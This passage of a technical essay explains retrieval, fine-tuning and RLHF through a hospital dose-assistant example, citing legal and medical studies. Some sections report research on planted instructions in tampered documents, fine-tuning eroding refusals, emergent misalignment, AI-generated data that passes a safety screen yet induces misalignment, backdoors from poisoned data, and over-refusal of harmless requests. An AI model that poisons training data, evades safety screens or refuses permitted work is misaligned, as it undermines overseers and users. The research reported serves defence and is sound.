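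If the corpus is small, the deployer can skip the search and place all of it in the context. A list of 300 drugs at 40 tokens a line comes to 12,000 tokens, which current models easily accept. The right line is then always present, so r is 1 and accuracy equals a. In the example, this design is more accurate as long as the longer context does not push a below 89.5%. However, the model now has to pick one line out of 300, and the office agents in *HANDBOOK.md* often broke the handbook even though they had all of it. The deployer also pays for the model to process the whole list at every question. At 3,000 characters a page, a 239-page guideline would come to about 205,000 tokens each time, which may make a search worthwhile again.

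### Improvements that do not add up

Vendors and researchers offer dozens of techniques for raising r and a, and usually test them one at a time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested them in combination, varying eight stages of the pipeline on eight sets of questions. The three most effective search techniques were reranking, labelling each passage with information about its document, and switching off a step that favours variety among the results. Their separate gains in the ranking score added up to 47%, but a pipeline that combined them gained 17%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from overlap, since reranking already does some of the same filtering as switching off the variety step.

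Changes that improved the search often differed from those that kept answers faithful to the passages, and some improved one but worsened the other. The best design also depended on the size of the corpus. The design that led on about 5,000 documents trailed by 13.7% at 200,000, and the ranking had already begun to change at 25,000. A hospital that tests its search on a sample folder may therefore choose the wrong design for the full collection. The old keyword method, used alone, scored 0.403 out of 1, close to the 0.436 of a recommended embedding model.

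All 17 combinations that Levy and colleagues checked gained less than would be expected from the gains of their parts, with a median shortfall of 41%. They trust the rankings more than the exact scores, because each configuration was tested on only 149 questions and a language model graded faithfulness. The shortfall is large enough that this imprecision does not matter much.

### The Stanford and Yale test of legal tools

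The most careful public test of retrieval in paid products comes from law, where Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the claims of two companies that sell legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, and an executive at its main rival, Thomson Reuters, had said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero in the Westlaw research service.

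The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing, so that they could not later select the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as points on which American appeal courts disagree or cases that a later court has overturned. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI (a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice guides) and GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader assessed 48 of the answers blind and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

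Each answer first received a grade of correct (true and relevant), incorrect (containing any false statement) or refusal. A correct answer was then grounded if its key statements cited valid and relevant legal sources, misgrounded if the cited source did not support them or did not apply, and ungrounded if they had no citation. Incorrect or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate, and refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

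The second grade is stricter than the usual notion of grounding in computer science, which requires only that the answer match the supplied passages. If the dose assistant faithfully quotes a guideline the hospital has withdrawn, its answer is grounded in the usual sense but misgrounded in the legal sense, which is the one that protects the patient.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
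|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

An answer can have more than one cause, so the shares in the lower half do not add up to 100%.

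AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the study's questions. All three products hallucinated less often, but two of them did so partly because they gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Practical Law's contained a hallucination, compared with 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Magesh and colleagues concluded that answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may slightly favor the products, since the team's prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

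The causes of error correspond to the two parts of the calculation. Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from finding the wrong sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source defining moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Westlaw more often found a helpful source but misread it. For example, it reported that the Supreme Court had established a point in *Robers v. United States* when the court had held the opposite. A better search would have done little to prevent errors like that. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

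Some of the errors would get past a reader who checked only that the cited case existed. Lexis+ AI stated a rule about searching cars and cited, in support, the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw sometimes repeated a proposition from an overturned case without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system suppressed citations to cases carrying a warning flag but kept the sentences that came from them. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answers removed the citation that would have let a lawyer discover it.

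### The vendors' reply

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Practical Law. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company objected that this tool was not intended for research into cases and statutes. The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the team's three requests for access to its Westlaw product. It then granted access, and the Westlaw product hallucinated nearly twice as often as LexisNexis's.

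Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", in a statement that Practice Source reproduced. LexisNexis (2024) instead pointed out how far ahead of its rival it was. It also narrowed its promise, which now covered real linked citations but not perfection.

The figures of 42% and 90% can both be true. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, because lawyers turn to research tools for those, and they state that their rates do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, but Thomson Reuters did not publish the tests behind its 90%, so buyers cannot check it. The disagreement gives deployers in any field a reason to collect the questions their own staff ask and measure accuracy on those.

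### Newer legal tools

Magesh and colleagues tested products from the spring of 2024, which the vendors have since replaced or rebuilt, so the rates of 17% to 33% apply to old software. Results from more recent tests are better, though none of these tests repeats the measurement on the same companies' products.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from American law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to practising lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymous answers. The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products reached 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the study compared retrieval from the web with retrieval from specialist databases. The databases gave better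 sources, by six points on average, but not more accurate answers. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that called for the latest information.

Vals AI made the task easier by telling every participant which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the main ways the 2024 tools had failed. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average. The results also depend on which products were included, since vendors could withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex dropped out, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have the most customers, but there is still no newer public result of this kind for either company.

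A lawyer also reads the tool's output before anyone else relies on it, and a randomized trial can measure how well the lawyer and the tool work together. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students realistic tasks such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each of the 127 students did two tasks with vLex's retrieval tool Vincent AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

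According to a passage of the study quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, the finished assignments contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI, 4 without AI and 11 with o1-preview. With roughly 250 assignments in each group, the difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful, and even 11 is a small number. Still, the result fits what retrieval should do and is more encouraging than the 2024 test. Students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the counts reflect the tool under supervision more than the tool alone. The trial ran in late 2024, and o1-preview is now several generations old.

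Supervision can also fail. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff. The cases he cited all existed. One brief cannot establish an error rate, but this is the same kind of fault as in 2024, a real source attached to a claim it does not support.

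### Gains and failures in medicine

In medicine, some systems earned near-perfect scores with retrieval, while others did better without it. Most of the results below come from *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic review of 35 studies.

| Task and model | Documents | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
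| Cardiology questions, DeepSeek R1 | one guideline | 78.9% correct | 94.7% correct |
| Cardiology questions, ChatGPT-4o | one guideline | 71.1% correct | 92.1% correct |
| Grading in trauma radiology, GPT-4 | selected reading list | 48% correct | 87% correct |
| Triage, referral and diagnosis in 2,000 hospital cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 million research abstracts | more accurate overall | less accurate overall |
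| Emergency care, Mixtral 8x7B | clinical guidelines | doctors rated it most useful | formal errors in 23% of answers with vector search |

The cardiology figures come from Alexandrou, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Acute Coronary Syndrome Guidelines*. They asked the models 38 questions based on a European guideline. Retrieval raised the number of correct answers from 30 to 36 for DeepSeek R1 and from 27 to 35 for ChatGPT-4o. The gains are large, but the test is small. With 36 right out of 38, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 83% and 99%. The questions were also written from the same guideline that the models could consult through retrieval.

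Retrieval helped both models even though the guideline dates from 2020 and may well have been in their training data. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, where they trained small models from scratch and controlled what text each was trained on. Retrieving passages from a model's own training text kept 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones. Evidently, a model cannot always reproduce what was in its training text. The largest of these models had 3 billion weights, so the percentages may not carry over to a leading commercial model, but the cardiology result suggests that such a model would still benefit from retrieving text it was trained on.

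*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Decision-Making in Emergency Care* (Noll, Windschmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the emergency-care system, a German study that compared keyword and vector search. Vector search was faster but introduced formal errors into 23% of the answers, and doctors found the model most useful without retrieval. Formal errors are not the same as wrong treatment advice, so the 23% is not a rate of harm. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also weak by current standards, and irrelevant passages are more likely to degrade a weak model's answers. In one of the sleep-medicine tests that Patel and colleagues review, and that some of them carried out, retrieval at first lowered the accuracy of the small model Llama-3-8B by 7.1%. Retrieval improved accuracy once the team split the source text by its table of contents and combined keyword with vector search.

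Patel and colleagues conclude that a narrow, authoritative corpus works better than a broad one. The table is consistent with that, but the successes and failures also involved different tasks. In the cardiology test, the model had to find an answer that was in the guideline. In the hospital cases, it had to work out what was wrong with a patient, which no abstract contains. The dose assistant's task is much closer to the cardiology test, which is encouraging for the hospital.

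The review also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained little or nothing from retrieval. This finding rests on a study in radiation oncology, but DeepSeek R1, which is also a reasoning model, gained almost 16 points in cardiology. Reasoning may make up for a missing textbook explanation, but it cannot produce a figure that a committee changed last month. All these results are tentative, because Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

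### Retrieval and safety

Supplying documents can also weaken a model's refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the model was safe on its own and the passages were harmless. One plausible reason is that developers train models to refuse mostly on questions without reference material. A deployer who relies on a developer's published safety tests should therefore repeat them with retrieval switched on. For the dose assistant, the tests should include requests that a hospital must refuse however good its documents are, such as how much of a drug would kill someone without leaving a trace.

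Tampered documents are a more obvious danger. Anyone who can add a file to the corpus can put text into the model's context, including false figures and planted instructions like those described in the previous section. That text then carries the authority of the hospital's own library. A passage written to match a common question will come up whenever somebody asks it. The defence is mostly ordinary record-keeping. The hospital should restrict who can add or change documents, log every change, have a second person approve changes to dose figures, and keep outside material in a separate collection.

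### The changed dose limit

The hospital has issued the guideline with the 3-gram limit and now has to make the assistant use it. Adding the new file to the index is easy, but the hospital must also remove the old guideline and its copies. The 4-gram figure may still appear in a ward handbook, a set of training slides and a template for discharge letters, each of which matches a question about the drug as closely as the guideline does. A keyword search of the corpus for every name the drug goes by will find most of these documents, and a pharmacist can then decide which to correct or withdraw.

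Similarity scores do not distinguish current documents from expired ones, so each document needs a record of its status, the date it took effect and the wards it covers. The search program can then exclude documents that are out of date or meant for another ward before it ranks the rest. Ordinary software enforces this rule strictly, and the rule works as long as the records are right. If no current passage about the drug remains, the program can refer the question to a pharmacist without calling the model, so the model cannot answer from its weights.

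Training biases the model towards the old figure, because most published sources still give 4 grams. Magesh and colleagues describe the same risk in law, where a model may follow the general rule instead of a local exception because it was trained on far more text supporting the rule. To measure this risk, hospital staff can write 100 questions about changed limits and run them three times. In the first run, they place the correct passage in the context by hand, so any wrong answer is a failure to use the passage. In the second, they use the real search and count how often it retrieves the right passage. In the third, they withhold the passage and check whether the assistant refers the question or gives the old figure. The three runs give a, r and b for the cases that matter most, and show whether the hospital should work on the prompt, the search or the hand-over.

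The hospital may not need a similarity search to find the dose limit. A program can recognise the drug's name, look up its row in the database of limits and insert that row into the context, leaving the text search for questions such as what to do when a patient's kidneys are failing. The dose checker from the first section reads its limit from the same database, so staff have only one figure to update. But if they forget to update it, the assistant will give the old limit of 4 grams and cite an official source for it, and the checker will accept the answer because it uses the same outdated figure.

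## Supervised fine-tuning as control by example

Unlike prompting and retrieval, supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The hospital could write several hundred dose questions with correct answers and train a model until it produces similar answers without instructions. But each example contains a format, a tone, a fact and a decision to answer, and the hospital cannot set the training program to learn only one of them.

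### What one update does

*Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, which trained a model to grade patients before surgery, used a typical format for its training examples. Each had an instruction describing the task, a summary of the patient, and the grade from I to V that anaesthesiologists had assigned. The instruction and summary form the context, and the grade is the answer the model should learn to give.

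Training looks for weights that make the wanted answers as probable as possible. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum over all examples and all tokens of their answers:

maximise Σ log p(wanted token | context, earlier tokens of the answer; weights)

This is the formula from the first section with a logarithm applied, which turns the product of probabilities into a sum. A wanted token with a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so the largest gains come from wanted tokens to which the model gives a low probability. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the sum, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the sum. It usually makes several passes, called epochs, through the whole set of examples.

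Suppose the answer to a question about a dose should begin with the drug's name. The model gives the name a probability of 0.20, the word "The" 0.70 and a third token 0.10, which the softmax calculates from the tokens' scores. A fine-tuning update increases the log-probability of the name by raising its score in proportion to 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowering the other two scores in proportion to 0.70 and 0.10. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the name's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 and that of "The" would fall to 0.39. Real steps are much smaller, and they shrink towards zero as the name's probability approaches 1.

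However, the program can change the scores only by changing the weights, and the model uses the same weights for every answer. An update that improves the first word of a dose answer therefore also slightly changes the model's answers to questions about discharge letters and its responses to requests it should refuse.

### Training fewer weights

The weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes this matrix, W, and trains two thin ones beside it. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x, the layer then calculates

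output = Wx + BAx

The two thin matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number. Their product has the same dimensions as W, but it can only express changes built from 16 basic patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs only such simple changes, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their tests. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, it also reduced the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

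B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update. The deployer can also remove the added matrices later to recover the original model, so the hospital can revert at once if a fine-tuned assistant starts to behave oddly.

### What examples teach well

Patel and colleagues reviewed 35 medical studies, seven of which relied mainly on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked best for narrow classification tasks with labelled data. A few hundred careful examples were often enough.

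In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) tested models on a task close to the hospital's hand-over rule. Each model had to decide whether a user's last question was unclear and, if so, ask a clarifying question that listed the possible meanings. They trained small models with LoRA on 3,509 conversations, of which 967 ended in an unclear question. Another 742 ended in a question that looked unclear but wasn't, such as one about "this division" from a user who had already named the division. The test set had 383 conversations, 104 of them unclear.

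| Model | Unclear questions flagged | Tricky but clear questions left alone | Overall accuracy | F1 of clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3 billion weights), prompted | 25% | 63% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned | 85% | 87% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B, prompted | 79% | 63% | 76.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48% | 92% | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93% | 48% | 73.1% | 81.9% |

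F1 combines precision, here the share of listed meanings that were right, with recall, the share of right meanings that the model listed. The scores of 56.8% before training and 89.7% after it are not cleanly comparable, because He and colleagues scored only the clarifying questions for conversations that a model had correctly flagged, 26 before training and 88 after. The fine-tuned model's recall of 87.7% was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.4%, but practically the same as the prompted 30B model's 87.1%.

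The more convincing gain is in deciding when to ask. The prompted models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol queried about half of the tricky but clear questions, while GPT-4o missed about half of the unclear ones. Fine-tuning corrected both kinds of error, but accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply when He and colleagues left the tricky examples out of training. Several hundred examples on either side define the boundary between clear and unclear questions more precisely than a written rule such as "ask only if the question is unclear".

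The test somewhat favoured the fine-tuned models because its questions came from the same collection as the training examples, though Granite 4.0 Micro kept its lead on new conversations about banking and telecommunications. The large models also used a single set of written rules, and a systematic search for a better prompt, such as GEPA's, might have narrowed the gap.

### Two clinical classifiers

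Fujita, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuned large Language model for extracting newly identified acute brain infarcts*, fine-tuned BERT, an older type of language model, to sort Japanese radiology reports into three groups: new stroke, old or already known stroke, and no stroke. Their version has only 110 million weights and assigns labels instead of writing text. On 834 reports from a different period, it caught 49 of the 55 new strokes (89%), but 30 of its 79 alerts (38%) were false alarms. Overall accuracy was still 92.3% because new strokes were rare.

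Fujita and colleagues also trained the model 15 times with the same examples and settings. Overall accuracy on a second set of reports stayed between 83.1% and 84.4%, but the share of old or known strokes that the model recognised ranged from 59% to 92%, because training involves some randomness. A deployer therefore needs to test each trained model on each type of case, since models trained on the same approved examples can behave differently.

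*Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain from a better prompt than from fine-tuning. The models read hospital records and looked for 22 complications of surgery. With one prompt covering all 22, the small model Qwen3 4B reached an F1 of 0.28 on 102 patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Asking about one complication at a time added 0.256. Training with LoRA then added 0.103, for a final score of 0.64, close to the human experts' 0.69. The training mostly removed false alarms, raising precision by 0.224 without improving recall. For the 14B model, it added almost nothing (0.001).

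A model trained on one hospital's records may also fit that hospital's data too closely. Patel and colleagues describe a stroke system that used fine-tuning and other methods. It classified 99.0% of cases correctly where it was developed, but 79.1% at one outside hospital.

### Why new facts are harder to teach

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave the classic reason for the hospital to keep the document search rather than train the 3-gram limit into the weights. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

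The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown facts. So learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorised them all, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had once answered reliably, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training early.

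Later research found the same effect in models newer than PaLM 2-S and looked for its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Its accuracy did not drop when it was trained only on known facts.

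They then used invented facts to test whether the models were running out of capacity. Facts about made-up names that resembled real ones, such as a city called Bergadena, made answers about real cities worse, and the effect grew with the number of facts. Facts about random codes had almost no effect, even with a million of them. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

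Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from training on new facts also depends on how concentrated those facts are. They used invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as a person's university or year of birth. When every training example of one kind was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. A small number of new facts did more harm alone than when mixed with known facts of the same kind.

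Both findings count against training on dose limits. The changed limits apply to familiar drugs, many with similar names, and a training set containing only those limits would consist entirely of new facts of one kind. The model would also have to unlearn the 4-gram figure, and these experiments did not test unlearning.

Training on answers that contain facts the model could not have produced from its own weights also rewards it for confidently stating things it doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,468 training examples to remove every claim that the base model, Qwen3 4B, could not recall consistently. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% with the original examples to 56% with the rewritten ones. Much of this improvement came from answering less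 often, as refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of correct claims fell by half. In a separate test of following instructions, the model trained on the rewritten examples refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Refusing more often may suit an assistant for dosing questions better than a general one.

### Limiting the forgetting

Stopping early, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, prevents most of the damage, but only because the model has not yet learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared several alternatives on the smallest Qwen model:

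| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard | 91% |
| LoRA and other limits on the weights | varied | 78% to 84% |
| Standard fine-tuning on known facts only | none in the training set | 95.8% |

The attention layers determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Training only these layers taught the model the form of the answers but almost none of the new facts, which suits a deployer who will supply the facts from documents. Self-distillation saves a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then adds a penalty during further training when the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. Dang and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of adding a small number of known facts near the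 end of training, which also reduced the errors substantially.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not make the answers less helpful. These results are good, but they cover only a model with 1.5 billion weights.

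LoRA's poor results may surprise deployers who choose it to protect what a model already does well. Vithanage, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, seem to have found the opposite. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to find signs of agitation in nursing notes, and saw no significant loss in performance when the model looked for malnutrition risks instead. But in that task the answer is in the note, so the model does not have to recall it. With only three repetitions, the study could also have missed a small loss.

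### Refusals and wider misconduct

Models also learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken this behavior. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on ordinary instruction datasets, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, one of these datasets, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. One likely reason is that the examples nearly always show an assistant doing what the user asks. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold today, but the same mechanism lets any update affect unrelated answers.

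The obvious remedy is to include some refusals in the training set. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the set, made models much safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior far beyond that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and did not disclose them to the user. Afterward, about 20% of the model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The questions were chosen to reveal the effect, so the 20% does not show how often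 it would occur in ordinary use.

A control experiment suggests why training on insecure code can cause broader misalignment. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become misaligned, although the code was equally flawed. The original training seems to have reinforced a general pattern of acting against the user, of which the flawed code was one instance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, saw the same effect after training on wrong advice in single fields, including health. A hospital whose training examples contain many wrong doses might therefore get a model that also misbehaves on tasks unrelated to dosing.

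The same OpenAI paper reports that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. Preventing misalignment is less certain. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to produce training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and given enough attempts, it succeeded. Adding clean data is not always safe either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that in small models, poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that appears only on a particular cue) once contrasting clean data was added.

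Both studies involved deliberate sabotage, which is unlikely if the hospital's pharmacists write the examples. It becomes a real concern if the hospital buys or downloads examples. In either case, the hospital has to test the trained model on subjects the training data doesn't cover, because reading the data is not enough.

### The hospital's answer format

An enforced output schema already guarantees the hospital's answer format without affecting the model's other behaviour. Fine-tuning could also teach the format reliably, but it may change how the model behaves elsewhere. It is more attractive for things a schema cannot enforce, such as choosing the right line from a crowded dose table, or when the hospital must run a small model on its own computers.

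If the hospital does train a model, each example should include the guideline passage in the context, so that the model can copy the limit instead of memorising it. One example can pair a withdrawn passage with an answer of 4 grams, and another can pair the current passage with 3 grams, so that the target answer depends on the passage and not on the drug's name. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing examples that strayed from the supplied documents made a model's answers more faithful to them. The training set should also contain referrals, refusals, and questions that look incomplete but aren't, such as one where the nurse gave the patient's weight two messages earlier.

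Before using the fine-tuned model, the hospital should compare it with the original model on dose questions, unrelated questions and requests it must refuse. It should also test the model on dose limits that changed after the training examples were written, because a model that has memorised the old limits will get these wrong.

Fine-tuning is better used for the hand-over rule than for the format. The hospital could train a small separate model only to flag questions with missing patient data, leaving the main assistant's weights unchanged. In He and colleagues' test, the best model flagged 84.5% of unclear questions and wrongly queried 2% to 4% of clear ones when it had only the conversation to go on. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 daily questions were incomplete, the hospital's model would miss about 15 of them and stop between 18 and 34 complete ones.

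That is worse than GPT-6 Astra, which failed to consult the user in 4% of attempts in a different test. But the hospital could run both models. If their mistakes were independent, about 0.6 incomplete questions a day would get past both, instead of 4. The true figure would probably be higher, because when a missing detail is hard to notice, both models are likely to miss it.

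## RLHF as control by reward

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write the right answer. That is easy for a dose table, but few people could write the ideal reply to a frightened relative, or say exactly how much doubt an uncertain answer should express. Many more could pick the better of two replies, and RLHF trains the model on these choices.

### From comparisons to a score

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes three stages of RLHF. The developer first fine-tunes a model on good examples to produce the starting model. People then compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the starting model's weights so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

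For the comparisons, the starting model typically writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks one. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, r, for a whole answer. A standard formula links these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, much as fine-tuning does with the wanted tokens.

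Only the gap between two reward scores is meaningful. If both answers are dangerous, one still wins the comparison. The gap also measures how reliably raters prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. It is large when nearly every rater prefers the tidier of two harmless answers, but there may be no gap when one answer contains a wrong dose that the raters don't notice.

### What the reward does to the probabilities

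In the last stage, the model answers a large set of questions and the reward model scores the answers. The training program raises the probability of those that score well and lowers that of the others. The best-known algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each step small. A penalty also limits how far the model can move over the whole run:

maximise: average reward − β × distance from the starting model

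The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the new model's answers, where p(y) is the probability of an answer y under the new model and p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without this penalty a model can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward model.

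A short derivation gives the ideal result. For one question, the quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

Now define a candidate solution, p\*:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

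β log Z − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p\*(y))

The first term does not depend on the new model. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible model is therefore p\*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to one.

Suppose the dose assistant's starting model gives a bad answer 5% of the time, every other answer scores 2 points higher, and β is 1. The other answers' share of 0.95 grows by a factor of e² = 7.39, to 7.02, while the bad answer's share stays at 0.05. After the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, the bad answer's probability is 0.05 / 7.07, or about 0.7%. At 1,000 questions a day, that is about 7 bad answers instead of 50.

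Halving β to 0.5 would reduce the figure to 0.1%, and doubling β to 2 would raise it to 1.9%. No finite reward brings it to zero. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 with β at 1 would require a gap of about 6.3, which corresponds to raters preferring the other answers 99.8% of the time, and people rarely agree that often.

If the scores are wrong, the same arithmetic makes the hospital's model more likely to give bad answers. Suppose raters prefer the bad answer, perhaps because it sounds more confident, and it scores 2 points higher than the rest. Its probability then rises from 5% to 28%, or to 74% with β at 0.5. A small β therefore makes training more effective but also makes the reward model's errors more harmful.

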